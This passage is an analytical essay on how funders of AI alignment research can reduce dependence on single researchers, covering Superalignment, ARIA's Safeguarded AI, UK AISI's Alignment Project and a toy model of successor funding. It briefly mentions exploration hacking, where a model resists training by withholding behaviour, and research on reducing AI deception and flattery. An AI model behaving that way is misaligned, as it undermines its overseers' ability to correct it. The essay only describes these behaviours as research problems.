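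Irving also built a team in government. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the institute's alignment team broke broad safety claims into smaller problems, including problems about debate, that people could work on in parallel. Irving then left again, and his new nonprofit, Resolution, began in 2026. Its founding team included Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the institute's alignment team, and more of their colleagues were due to follow. Others at Resolution came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn.

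If a funder had paid the institute for a second debate researcher to protect its work on debate, that person might have left with the first. The idea would have survived, but the institute would have lost its work on it. Funders who want to reduce key-person risk should decide whether they want to protect the idea or the institute, because the colleague who best understands the idea's champion may also be the most willing to follow them.

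Resolution's aim is now also wider than debate, which it will pursue alongside learning theory, game theory and other lines of research, because its founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. For instance, they say debate is useless if its safe outcomes exist in theory but training never reaches them, and they hope learning theorists in the same building can help. Research directors will have substantial freedom over direction and hiring, which should make each area less dependent on Irving, although they all report to him. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names that foundation as Resolution's only initial funder, so many agendas could soon share one leader and one funder.

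### What ended with OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead it, with four years to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, according to Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024). OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it at large scale.

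Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Neither complaint is about the team's technical ideas, so its dissolution is very weak evidence of whether those ideas were good.

Work on most of those ideas continued elsewhere. The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one without holding it back. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the model that supplied the labels. Arb Research's review of 2025 outputs lists two further papers on this question, both from outside OpenAI. Leike went to Anthropic, where the same review lists him as head of the Scalable Alignment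 team. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has published little research.

The plan to automate alignment research also resurfaced at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems invent training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced these failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general ability. Jan Hendrik Kirchner had co-written the Superalignment team's 2023 paper, so the plan was carried over partly by someone who already knew it. The new work is much narrower than the original plan because it covers only failures that public benchmarks can measure.

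Besides people, OpenAI lost the programme that had joined these lines of research together, including its deadline and its claim on a fifth of the company's computing power. A researcher who moves to another company can take an idea along, but not a promise of computing power. In late 2025 Arb Research found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. The company still had several safety teams and published a good deal, including work by former Superalignment researchers such as Leo Gao and Bowen Baker.

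Superalignment also shows that a second leader offers less protection when both leaders share an employer, a funder and grievances. If each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, and they decide independently, both will leave in only 1% of years. But a quarrel with management can give both a reason to leave in the same week, which makes losing both more likely than that.

### An agenda that changed because of its results

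An agenda can also change while its leader stays. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers published negative results on sparse coding and gave it lower priority because it had not helped enough with practical tasks. Their leader, Neel Nanda, described a broader shift towards problems that researchers can test on today's models in a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

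Other funders can learn more from this change than from a departure, because the people who knew the work best gave technical reasons that outsiders can check. Christiano describes the most ambitious interpretability research as quite similar to his own agenda at ARC, so Google DeepMind's disappointing results should also lower a funder's confidence in ARC somewhat. The results do not refute ARC's approach, because ARC never needed explanations that a person could read.

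Small programmes that their own leaders closed on the merits are harder to find. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a course of up to five weeks in which participants were to attempt the hardest part of alignment. The course drew 298 applicants, about half of them with doctorates. Its organiser blames the failure largely on mistakes that better planning could fix, so the failure doesn't show whether the research directions were promising.

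### How much three cases can support

At least some of the technical work continued after each of these departures, but this is very weak evidence about how often agendas survive. Even if 63% of agendas disappeared when their leaders left, three picked at random would all survive about 5% of the time. These agendas also weren't picked at random. Like the revival of neural networks, they are easy to study because their leaders are famous and other people kept publishing.

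The leaders also had advantages that Byrnes and Demski lack. ARC had a paid team, debate had researchers at one of the largest AI companies, and Superalignment's staff could choose between wealthy employers. Christiano and Irving kept writing papers with their former colleagues. These cases don't show what would happen to an agenda with one researcher and one grant.

The cases are more useful as counterexamples. ARC's team set a productive new goal while its founder was mostly elsewhere, so an agenda does not always decline when its originator is absent. Superalignment ended for reasons unrelated to its ideas, so the end of a programme does not always mean its ideas failed. Finding out whether either pattern is common would require a complete list of cases. Arb Research has published three yearly reviews and says it also tracks work that did not succeed. Someone could take the names in the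 first review, find out who has since moved on, and check which of their agendas people still work on.

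## When a successor is worth more than another agenda

A funder with many agendas can object that it doesn't need successors. If it supports twenty agendas with unrelated champions and one champion leaves, it loses only a twentieth of its programme. It can use the money for second researchers to start more agendas instead. Investors limit the risk from any single company in much the same way, by owning shares in many.

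This objection is correct about how predictable the results are. Suppose a funder supports twenty agendas, and each has a champion with a 47% chance of staying until the work is done. About nine agendas should finish, and usually between seven and twelve. With 100 agendas, the funder should expect 47 to finish, give or take about five, which is a narrower range in proportion. But the expected share that finishes is 47% in both cases, so adding more agendas of the same kind doesn't reduce the share that stops early.

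Departures therefore lower the expected value of every agenda that needs more time than its champion is likely to stay, however many other agendas the funder supports. A successor can raise that value, but whether one is worth funding depends on how much the same salary would achieve elsewhere.

### A model of the choice

The model below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. It compares two ways to spend the same budget: on lone agendas, which have a champion and no successor, or on fewer agendas that each have a successor in training. It has six inputs:

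- *h* is the yearly rate at which champions leave. At *h* = 0.15, about 14% leave in any year and the average stay is 6.7 years.
- *T* is the number of years the agenda needs.
- *q* is the chance that the successor can take over if the champion leaves.
- *r* is the fraction of the agenda's promise that remains after a departure, since the departure may itself be evidence against the agenda.
- *d* is the fraction of quality lost to dilution, for instance because training takes up the champion's time.
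- *c* is the cost of an agenda with a successor, where a lone agenda costs 1.

If the champion leaves at a constant rate *h* per year, the probability that they stay for all *T* years is *s* = e^(−*hT*). At *h* = 0.15, this probability is 74% for a two-year agenda, 47% for a five-year one and 22% for a ten-year one.

Suppose an agenda without a successor is worth 1 if its champion finishes it and nothing if the champion leaves early. Its average value is then *s*. An agenda with a successor is worth (1 − *d*) × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q* × *r*) on average. Here *s* covers the cases in which the champion stays, and (1 − *s*) × *q* × *r* covers those in which the successor takes over. Dilution, *d*, applies to both because the champion has to train the successor before anyone knows whether the champion will leave.

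Dividing that value by *c* gives the value per unit of money. It exceeds *s*, the figure for a lone agenda of equal merit, when

*q* × *r* > *s* × (*c*/(1 − *d*) − 1) / (1 − *s*)

The right-hand side is the threshold a successor has to beat. With *c* = 1.6 and *d* = 0.1, it is about 0.70 for a five-year agenda and 0.22 for a ten-year one. For a two-year agenda it is 2.2, which no successor can beat because *q* and *r* cannot exceed 1. The same is true of any agenda shorter than about 3.8 years.

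Suppose a budget can pay for sixteen agendas without successors or ten with them. Each successor has a 50% chance of being able to take over after a departure, and if one does, the agenda keeps 60% of its promise, so *q* × *r* is 0.30. The table gives the expected results, measured in finished agendas of full quality.

| Years needed | Sixteen lone agendas | Ten agendas with successors |
|---|---|---|
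| 2 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time moves the threshold as follows.

| Change | Threshold, five-year agenda | Threshold, ten-year agenda |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Champions leave less often (*h* = 0.10) | No successor suffices | 0.45 |
| Champions leave more often (*h* = 0.20) | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Cheaper successor (*c* = 1.3) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
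| Dearer successor (*c* = 2.0) | No successor suffices | 0.35 |
| No dilution (*d* = 0) | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Twice the dilution (*d* = 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.29 |

The length of the agenda matters most in practice, because an estimate of how long a theory needs could easily be wrong by a factor of two, whereas a funder can read the cost off a budget. For errors of 10%, cost matters more than length. Raising *c* by a tenth lifts the five-year threshold to 0.86, while adding half a year lowers it only to 0.61. Dilution matters less than one might expect from the arguments about it, since a second researcher would have to destroy about half the agenda's quality to push the ten-year threshold above 0.6.

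There is little evidence on how often the champions of small agendas leave. Pawar (2025) repeats a figure from the investment firm SignalFire, which put Anthropic's retention at 80% for employees hired over the previous two years. If 80% of staff stay for at least two years, *h* is about 0.11, the ten-year threshold rises to 0.38, and no successor is worth the money on a five-year agenda. Champions of small agendas may leave more often than this estimate suggests, because some of those Anthropic employees had probably arrived only months earlier and because Anthropic pays far better than a small grant does.

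Two simplifications make successors look more valuable than they are. In the model, a lone agenda is worth nothing once its champion leaves, but other people revived at least a quarter of the abandoned software projects. Even a 10% chance that somebody would continue the agenda anyway, at full value, raises the ten-year threshold from 0.22 to 0.40. The model also includes the cost of all of a lone agenda's planned years, although a funder can stop paying when the champion leaves. Counting only the years that people work raises the ten-year threshold to about 0.32, even if the departure reveals nothing bad about the agenda.

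A champion who moves to a company may also continue the work there, as Jan Leike did after Superalignment, but this happens less reliably than one might hope. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises research by Jurowetzki and colleagues on 143,000 AI researchers, whose work became less cited, disruptive and novel the longer they spent in industry.

### When the next agenda is worse, or nobody can lead it

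The threshold applies when the funder could put its money into another agenda of equal merit. If that alternative is only half as good, the threshold drops to 0.40 for a five-year agenda and 0.13 for a ten-year one. Even then, no successor is worth the money for a two-year agenda.

In commercial research, the best project can be worth far more than the next best. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all profits, depending on the sample. If the value of alignment agendas is similarly concentrated, a funder who knows which one is best should protect it before starting another.

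But a funder may not know how good the next agenda is. The United States initially backed five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, and the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge seemed one of the two best. The authorities cancelled its production plant eleven months later, but countries with less money eventually came to prefer the method. A funder comparing two young theories probably has less evidence than the physicists did, so it should hesitate to assume that the next agenda is much worse.

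Money may also be easier to find than people who can lead an agenda. If the funder has already backed everyone it considers capable, it has nothing else in the field to spend a second salary on. The successor then only has to make up for dilution, so the threshold falls to 0.10 for a five-year agenda and 0.03 for a ten-year one.

However, someone who could direct an existing agenda might also be able to start one. If that person became a successor instead, the field would lose a new agenda. In this case a funder should count people instead of money, which makes *c* equal to 2. No successor is then good enough for the five-year agenda, and the threshold for the ten-year agenda is 0.35. Scarcity of leaders is therefore a strong argument for succession only when the candidate is much better at continuing an agenda than at inventing one.

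### Successors leave too

In the calculations so far, a successor who takes over stays until the agenda ends. Suppose instead that successors leave at the same rate as champions and nobody replaces them. Even if the successor never leaves before the champion does, the ten-year threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.52, and no successor is good enough for a five-year agenda. If the funder trains a new successor after every handover, the threshold is 0.38 for a ten-year agenda and 0.77 for a five-year one. Most of the benefit for long agendas therefore comes from keeping the second post filled rather than from a single hire.

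Successors may leave sooner than champions. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Schneier on Security, 2026) cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. The ratio compares two extreme groups and concerns universities, so it would be smaller between a typical successor and a typical champion. Still, funders would want promising young researchers as successors, and companies want them too.

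### When one success is enough

If one good solution to alignment is enough, a second adds little, so funders may not care how many agendas finish. This seems to favour trying as many ideas as possible.

The economist Richard Nelson gave the classic argument for such parallel research in 1961, using an invented example that Scherer retells. An air force wants one new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and test, and has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a bad one takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. Building two at once lowers the expected cost to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months, because it reduces the chance of having only bad designs from 60% to 36%.

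Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper plan, in which the air force builds one prototype at a time and starts again whenever the design is bad. With up to three attempts, this plan costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Parallel research is therefore mainly a way to finish sooner. Scherer finds that running more projects at once is worthwhile when success is worth more or when each project is less likely to succeed, and both conditions plausibly hold for alignment.

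That does not settle whether the parallel agendas should have successors. Suppose each finished agenda has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem, or 18% after dilution. With the same budget as before, sixteen lone ten-year agendas have a 52% chance of producing at least one solution, while ten agendas with successors have a 58% chance. For five-year agendas, the chances are 80% for the lone ones and 70% for those with successors. In both cases, the better option is the same as when every finished agenda counted.

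Nelson's work is more useful for deciding when to hire the successor. His earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), recommends parallel projects most strongly when the project seeks a large advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Once the prototypes have been tested, most of the money goes to one design. A funder could similarly back several champions without successors for two years, then pay for successors on the agendas that look best.

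At *h* = 0.15, about 26% of the champions would leave during the two-year wait, and a successor could protect only the remaining eight years of a ten-year agenda. The threshold would then be 0.34 if the next agenda were equally good. If the first two years had shown this agenda to be twice as good as the next, the threshold would be 0.19, slightly lower than at the start.

The plan works only if two years of research can show whether an agenda is failing. A test flight can show that a fighter is bad, but few theoretical agendas have an equivalent test. ARC is an exception because Christiano estimates that a failure could well show within a year. A funder considering a second leader there has a good reason to wait. Waiting is harder to justify where no such test is coming, because the delay leaves less time to pass on tacit knowledge and brings little information.

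### When departures happen together

The portfolio objection relies on champions leaving independently of one another. If each of twenty champions independently has a 14% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least half leave in the same year is about one in 7,000. Now suppose that each year has a one-in-ten chance of a hiring rush, and that each champion has a 50% chance of leaving in a rush year and a 10% chance in any other year. The average is still 14%, but the chance that at least half leave in the same year is now about one in 17.

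There are signs of such rushes in AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that companies hire from "the same small pool of researchers" and that four co-founders of the company Thinking Machines left within a year. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced within two days of each other that they were leaving Google DeepMind for different rivals (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). An analysis by the data company Zeki, reported by Fortune (2026), found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining engineers while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were struggling.

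Departures can also cluster when nobody is recruiting. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their reasons varied, but Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) identifies ethical concerns as the common theme.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Large companies employ so many senior researchers that several will sometimes leave in one week by chance, and journalists write about those weeks. Also, most of these people were building more capable AI rather than leading alignment agendas.

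A closer case is Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may be absorbing too much of the safety community's talent, and that one danger is over-exposure to a single point of failure. He joined anyway because he thought his work on Claude's values and character would go notably better there. He and Amanda Askell, the two people Arb Research lists under model specs and constitutions, now share an employer, as Superalignment's two leaders did.

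Correlated departures weaken the case for successors as well as for portfolios. If the successor leaves for the same reason as the champion in 30% of departures, a *q* of 0.50 becomes 0.35. With *r* at 0.6, *q* × *r* falls from 0.30 to 0.21, just below the threshold for a ten-year agenda, so funding another lone agenda becomes slightly better than funding a successor.

Losing a funder has the same effect, and not only on an agenda with a single grant, such as brain-like AGI safety. If one large foundation left the field, many agendas could lose both their champions and their successors in the same year, so neither funding a successor nor funding another agenda would offer much protection.

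Several ideas can also fail for the same reason. Scherer warns that parallel trials are worth less when one organisation runs them all and favours the same broad approaches. A funder that starts ten agendas to suit its own taste may have fewer independent chances of success than it thinks, which weakens the case for funding another lone agenda instead of a successor.

### How AI changes the calculation

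AI is already doing much of the research at the companies that build it. Anthropic set out a way to track this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

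METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the results of this work in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

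If a ten-year alignment agenda sped up as much, it might take only five years, and the threshold would rise from 0.22 to 0.70. But conceptual work may speed up less than experiments. Suppose half of a ten-year agenda is coding, experiments and routine proofs, and AI makes that half five times faster. The agenda then takes six years, and the threshold is 0.53. In both cases AI weakens the argument for a successor, since the champion has less time in which to leave.

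Job offers from AI companies work in the other direction. Axios reports that some researchers think their expertise will command high pay for only a limited time, because AI may soon automate more of their work. Anyone who believes this has a reason to take a company's offer now. If AI halved the time an agenda needs but also doubled the rate at which champions leave, the two effects would cancel, because *h* and *T* affect the threshold only through their product.

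AI could also make it easier for a successor to take over a research agenda. A successor with good AI tools needs less skill in coding and experiments, and the tools are getting better at judgement too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

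Expertise still affects how much people get out of AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people usually made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If the same is true of alignment theory, a successor who understands the agenda will get more out of AI than a newcomer with only the papers. Companies will want to hire that person too, which could lower *q* again.

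People may not need to finish an agenda themselves. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that an incomplete agenda can still direct future research by AIs towards problems they might otherwise neglect. On this view, *T* is the time until AI can take over the work, even if people would need decades to finish it. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher that can make progress on alignment by March 2028. A funder who expected OpenAI to succeed would need a champion to stay for only about fifteen months from the end of 2026. At *h* = 0.15 there is an 83% chance of that, and under the model the funder has no reason to pay for a successor.

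The replies to Nesov show why this could be too simple. Nikola Jurkovic argues that AI agents will probably not pursue an agenda that company leaders do not respect, so its supporters need to win credibility now. John Wentworth expects outsiders to have access to nearly the best models, and thinks the scarce resource will be skill in using AI researchers productively. Either way, an agenda would be in a poor position if its only expert had just left, even if it had good papers. A successor could be most valuable around the handover to AI, but the model leaves this out because it weights every year of work equally.

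Another reply, from Charbel-Raphaël, is that short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. This does not change the choice between a successor and another agenda of the same kind, since both become less useful by the same factor. But if the alternative is research that could make existing AI systems safer within a year or two, and that research is now worth ten times as much, it is a better choice than any successor on a ten-year agenda.

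Few funders can be sure which of these situations they are in. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much good a given strategy could do in it. Suppose a funder thinks the agenda is equally likely to need three more years, after which AI takes over the work, or ten. If success would matter equally in both scenarios, the threshold is 0.59. It falls to 0.44 if success would matter twice as much in the longer scenario, and rises to 0.78 if success would matter twice as much in the shorter one. A funder who sees a 50% chance of short timelines may therefore still have good reason to pay for an excellent successor, but not for an average one.

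## What funders can do about dependence on one person, and what it costs

A funder who looks for an excellent successor may not find one. Funders already use several other measures that could make an agenda less dependent on its champion, although they adopted most of them for other reasons. Some help pass on the champion's judgement, while others protect only the open problems, the staff or the grant.

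### A fixed term with a prepared handover

ARIA, the British research agency, plans for its programme directors to leave. It usually appoints them for three years, with a possible two-year extension, as ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains. The limit is mainly meant to create urgency, since a director with little time has a reason to cut weak projects early. But it also means everyone knows roughly when the director will leave, and ARIA pays for a senior technical colleague to work beside the director.

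One of its programmes, the £59 million Safeguarded AI, has changed directors. The first was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. Under his original plan, before an AI system could help run a power grid, for example, people would agree on a mathematical model of the grid and the maximum acceptable risk of a blackout. The AI would then have to supply its control software with a proof that, in the model, the risk stays below that limit. A "gatekeeper" would check the proof before letting the software run. Dalrymple hoped that working examples would build international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

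The programme had three parts. Some teams would build the mathematical tools, others would develop AI systems specialised in using them, and the rest would try the method on real problems.

Dalrymple changed the plan in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills he had meant to pay specialist teams to develop. A competition for that money was about to close, and he thought it more likely than not that he would select nobody. He had not thought of cancelling it until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it in a conversation with him and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist. The chief executive agreed.

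By the end of April 2026, Ammann had become programme director and Dalrymple had become technical adviser, a change ARIA describes as his decision. She had helped run the programme since before its launch, and ARIA writes on the programme's public page, *Safeguarded AI*, that she had "effectively been running" it alongside him. The teams building the tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives. ARIA has also appointed Agustín Martínez Suñé, a researcher in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), as Science + Technology Lead, a title it has used for Ammann's old job. So the programme again has a second person who could learn to direct it.

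In May 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, set out what would continue.

| Part of the programme | Original thesis (2024) | Version 2.0 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical tools | Aimed mainly at control of physical systems | Kept, with a wider scope and £18 million from the cancelled part |
| Specialised AI systems | Teams would train AI to use the tools | Dropped |
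| Applications | Physical systems such as energy grids | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |
| Wider aim | Agreement that powerful AI needs a gatekeeper | A society more resilient to the effects of AI |

ARIA says its programmes are "designed to outlive their founders", and so far this one has. The programme has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. But Dalrymple still advises the programme, which is due to end in late 2027, so it has not run for long without him. Ammann also says it is an open question who will maintain the tools and their documentation after the programme ends.

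The tools survived better than the argument they were built to support. Supporters of the dilution argument can't blame the successor for this, because Dalrymple cancelled the specialised AI work months before the handover, and in the same interview he named a provably secure firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. Ammann inherited a change of direction that he had begun and that she had helped discuss.

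Directing a funding programme also differs from originating a theory, because a director sets goals and chooses teams, while the researchers under contract have most of the technical knowledge. If Dalrymple had left without warning, those researchers would still have known how to do their work, whereas Byrnes and Demski have no such teams to continue theirs. ARIA had another advantage in its new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who once led an American defence programme on formally verified software. Few people who take over a small alignment agenda will report to someone who already knows the subject.

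The deadline could do more harm than good when applied to the main advocate of a long theoretical agenda, because it would make a possible departure certain. Byrnes's support from Astera began in August 2022. Under ARIA's usual terms, he would have needed an extension in August 2025 and would have to stop in August 2027, whether or not anyone could replace him.

A scheduled departure does have the benefit of not making candidates wonder what is wrong with the work, as they might if a champion quit in the middle of a grant. Still, the second post is probably the more useful part of ARIA's model for small agendas. A funder can pay someone to co-direct an agenda for two or three years without requiring the champion to leave at the end.

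### Problems that outsiders can take up

Instead of training one person to understand a whole agenda, a funder can pay researchers to break it into problems that specialists can solve without understanding all of it. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried this on a large scale.

The team starts from a claim a developer would want to make, such as that a model is safe to use for a certain range of tasks, and works out what must be true for it to hold. For a model trained by debate, Pfau explains, somebody must show that training has settled, and somebody else must show that the debaters are honest once it has. Showing that training has settled is hard because of exploration hacking, in which a model keeps training from changing it by not trying behaviour that would be reinforced. One group could study this problem using learning theory while another searches for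 inputs that make an apparently well-behaved model misbehave. The groups can work independently, and the team planned to fund as many attempts on each problem as possible.

To attract newcomers, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the problems by academic discipline and advises readers to go straight to their own discipline. Funding came through the Alignment Project, an international fund the institute launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By 20 February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

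UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one applicant in thirteen. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged around £450,000. This level of demand is good evidence that researchers outside the field will work on alignment when somebody describes the problems and pays for the work, which the earlier comparison with the life sciences left in doubt.

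It is weaker evidence that the fund reduced anyone's key-person risk. One of the three projects the institute chose to describe is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. Arb Research lists only two people under that agenda, so the grant helps a thinly staffed line of work, but it goes to the organisation of the agenda's own champion, Bengio. In the second project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris apply the theory of incentives to AI systems. The third, by the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, tests a training method that Silverstein developed with a colleague. Projects like the last two bring new ideas into alignment, but they may also create new agendas that depend on one or two people.

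The champion has to do much of the work of splitting an agenda, which means finding the gaps, stating them precisely and noticing when a solution to the stated problem would not help with the real one. Helpers also need the champion's time. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, every shortlisted applicant got four weeks with an assigned research sponsor to improve the proposal. If sponsors spent only two hours a week on each of the 101 applicants, the total would be about 800 hours, or nearly half a year of one person's work, before any research began. A champion working alone can't spare that much time, though an institute with several alignment researchers can.

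The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones. A university can wait for the money more easily than an independent researcher can. Milestones also favour questions that can be answered on a predictable schedule, so they could add to the pressure to do publishable work, a pressure that worries opponents of broadening.

A list of problems also reflects what its writers know. UK AISI acknowledged that its list was most detailed where its own teams and collaborators had worked, and that many of the alignment questions therefore concerned debate and related methods. If those people left, the grantees could finish their separate projects, but somebody else would have to judge whether the results fitted together. Naur's second group of programmers lacked that kind of judgement.

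Many of those people, including Irving, left to found Resolution. It had launched by June under its first name, Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*), and by August it was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives family reasons for moving back to California and says he will keep advising the institute, so his departure is no evidence against the team's research. He also invited experienced researchers to apply for his job.

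The second round of the Alignment Project has not happened. In February the institute said that applications would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* told applicants that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer further academic grants. The notice gives no reason, and outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was the loss of the team that ran the first round or a change of budget or priorities. In October the institute was still recruiting for its alignment work, and UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* included a post leading research on the risks of AI agents.

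Sixty projects now have grants that may run out before the work is done, and their sponsor has not promised another round of the same kind. Splitting an agenda among many researchers protects it against the loss of any one of them, but does less to protect it against the loss of the fund or of the few people who know why each problem is on the list.

### Paying for a third member of CORAL

The most direct measure is to pay another researcher to join the champion. Vanessa Kosoy requested money for this on Manifund, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, to hire a third researcher for CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Its existing members were Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor.

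The listing is marked "Not funded", with $0 raised and no comments, and gives no date or target amount. The money would have paid for about one year of salary, employment costs, overheads and conference travel. Kosoy planned to find a suitable person, train them and write papers with them on the group's main subjects. These include how learning algorithms exploit the fact that the world is made of reusable parts, and how an agent should reason about its own reasoning, for example to avoid mistakes it cannot undo.

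The result doesn't show whether the agenda has merit, since donors on one platform may not fund a request because they doubt the research, have spent their budgets, or never saw it. CORAL also had other supporters. Kosoy reports spending about $400,000 in the previous year, with money from ARIA, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

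The selection argument gets no support from this case either, because no researcher had a funded post to decline.

If $400,000 supported two people and their expenses, a third person would cost roughly $200,000 a year. Kosoy acknowledges that the group might find nobody, that it might hire someone who turns out not to be skilled enough, or that the chosen line of research might fail. The first two risks concern succession, and a short trial before a long contract would reduce the second.

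One year is too short a term for training a successor. Fifteen months at ARC were not enough for Matolcsi, and the patent study suggests that working partnerships gain value over several years. A donor who funds only one year pays for most of the training but gets little of the benefit, and the new researcher will spend part of that year looking for the next salary. Promising three years of funding, with a chance for either side to stop after the first six months, would probably be better.

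Adding a third person would also do less to protect CORAL from the loss of one researcher than adding a second would for an agenda like Byrnes's, because Appel already knows CORAL's theory. The agenda's survival depends more on whether he could direct it alone than on the size of the group. A prospective donor could ask him and Kosoy about this at no cost.

### Fellowships, written explanations and recorded decisions

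Mentoring fellowships pair junior researchers with an established one, usually for a few months. The funder pays a stipend and some running costs, and the champion contributes time. A champion who met four fellows for two hours a week each over twelve weeks would spend 96 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. Spending five hours a week with one successor for two years would take about five times as many hours.

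Fellowships are therefore a cheap way to find candidates, such as the two mentees who became Demski's coauthors, but a poor way to finish training them. The most useful thing a funder gets from a fellowship may be the champion's opinion of who deserves a longer post.

That longer post is often missing. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers who could join founding teams now limits how much funders can spend on alignment. It also says it does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship, and admits this could reduce their opportunities. It would like someone to create positions such as postdoctoral fellowships for young researchers with their own agendas. If every organisation prefers experienced staff, they will recruit successors from one another without adding to the number in the field.

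A young researcher in such a post might spend half the week on a champion's agenda and half on their own ideas. The champion would get less help, but would be training someone to produce ideas independently. Studies of dead scientists' collaborators suggest that this ability matters most. The funder would also get a fallback, since the researcher's own agenda might turn out well even if the champion never leaves.

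Writing costs less than either and can preserve the champion's ideas, though the compiler and laser cases suggest it would preserve much less of their judgement. A funder could pay an editor to interview the champion and draft the explanations, so that the champion only has to correct them. Demski's unposted recordings are a good candidate for this help.

Decisions are probably the most valuable thing to record. Whenever the agenda changes course, its champion could note which options were available, which seemed best and what result would show the choice was wrong. Most papers leave this out because they describe only the approach that worked. A log of abandoned approaches could save a successor months of repeating them.

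The log could also be used to test candidates. Before seeing the champion's choice, a candidate would write down what they would do next and why. Early disagreement should not be a concern, because researchers in the TASTE study often disagreed before they had talked. It would be more informative to see whether the candidate's reasons improve over a year, and whether they are sometimes right when the champion is wrong.

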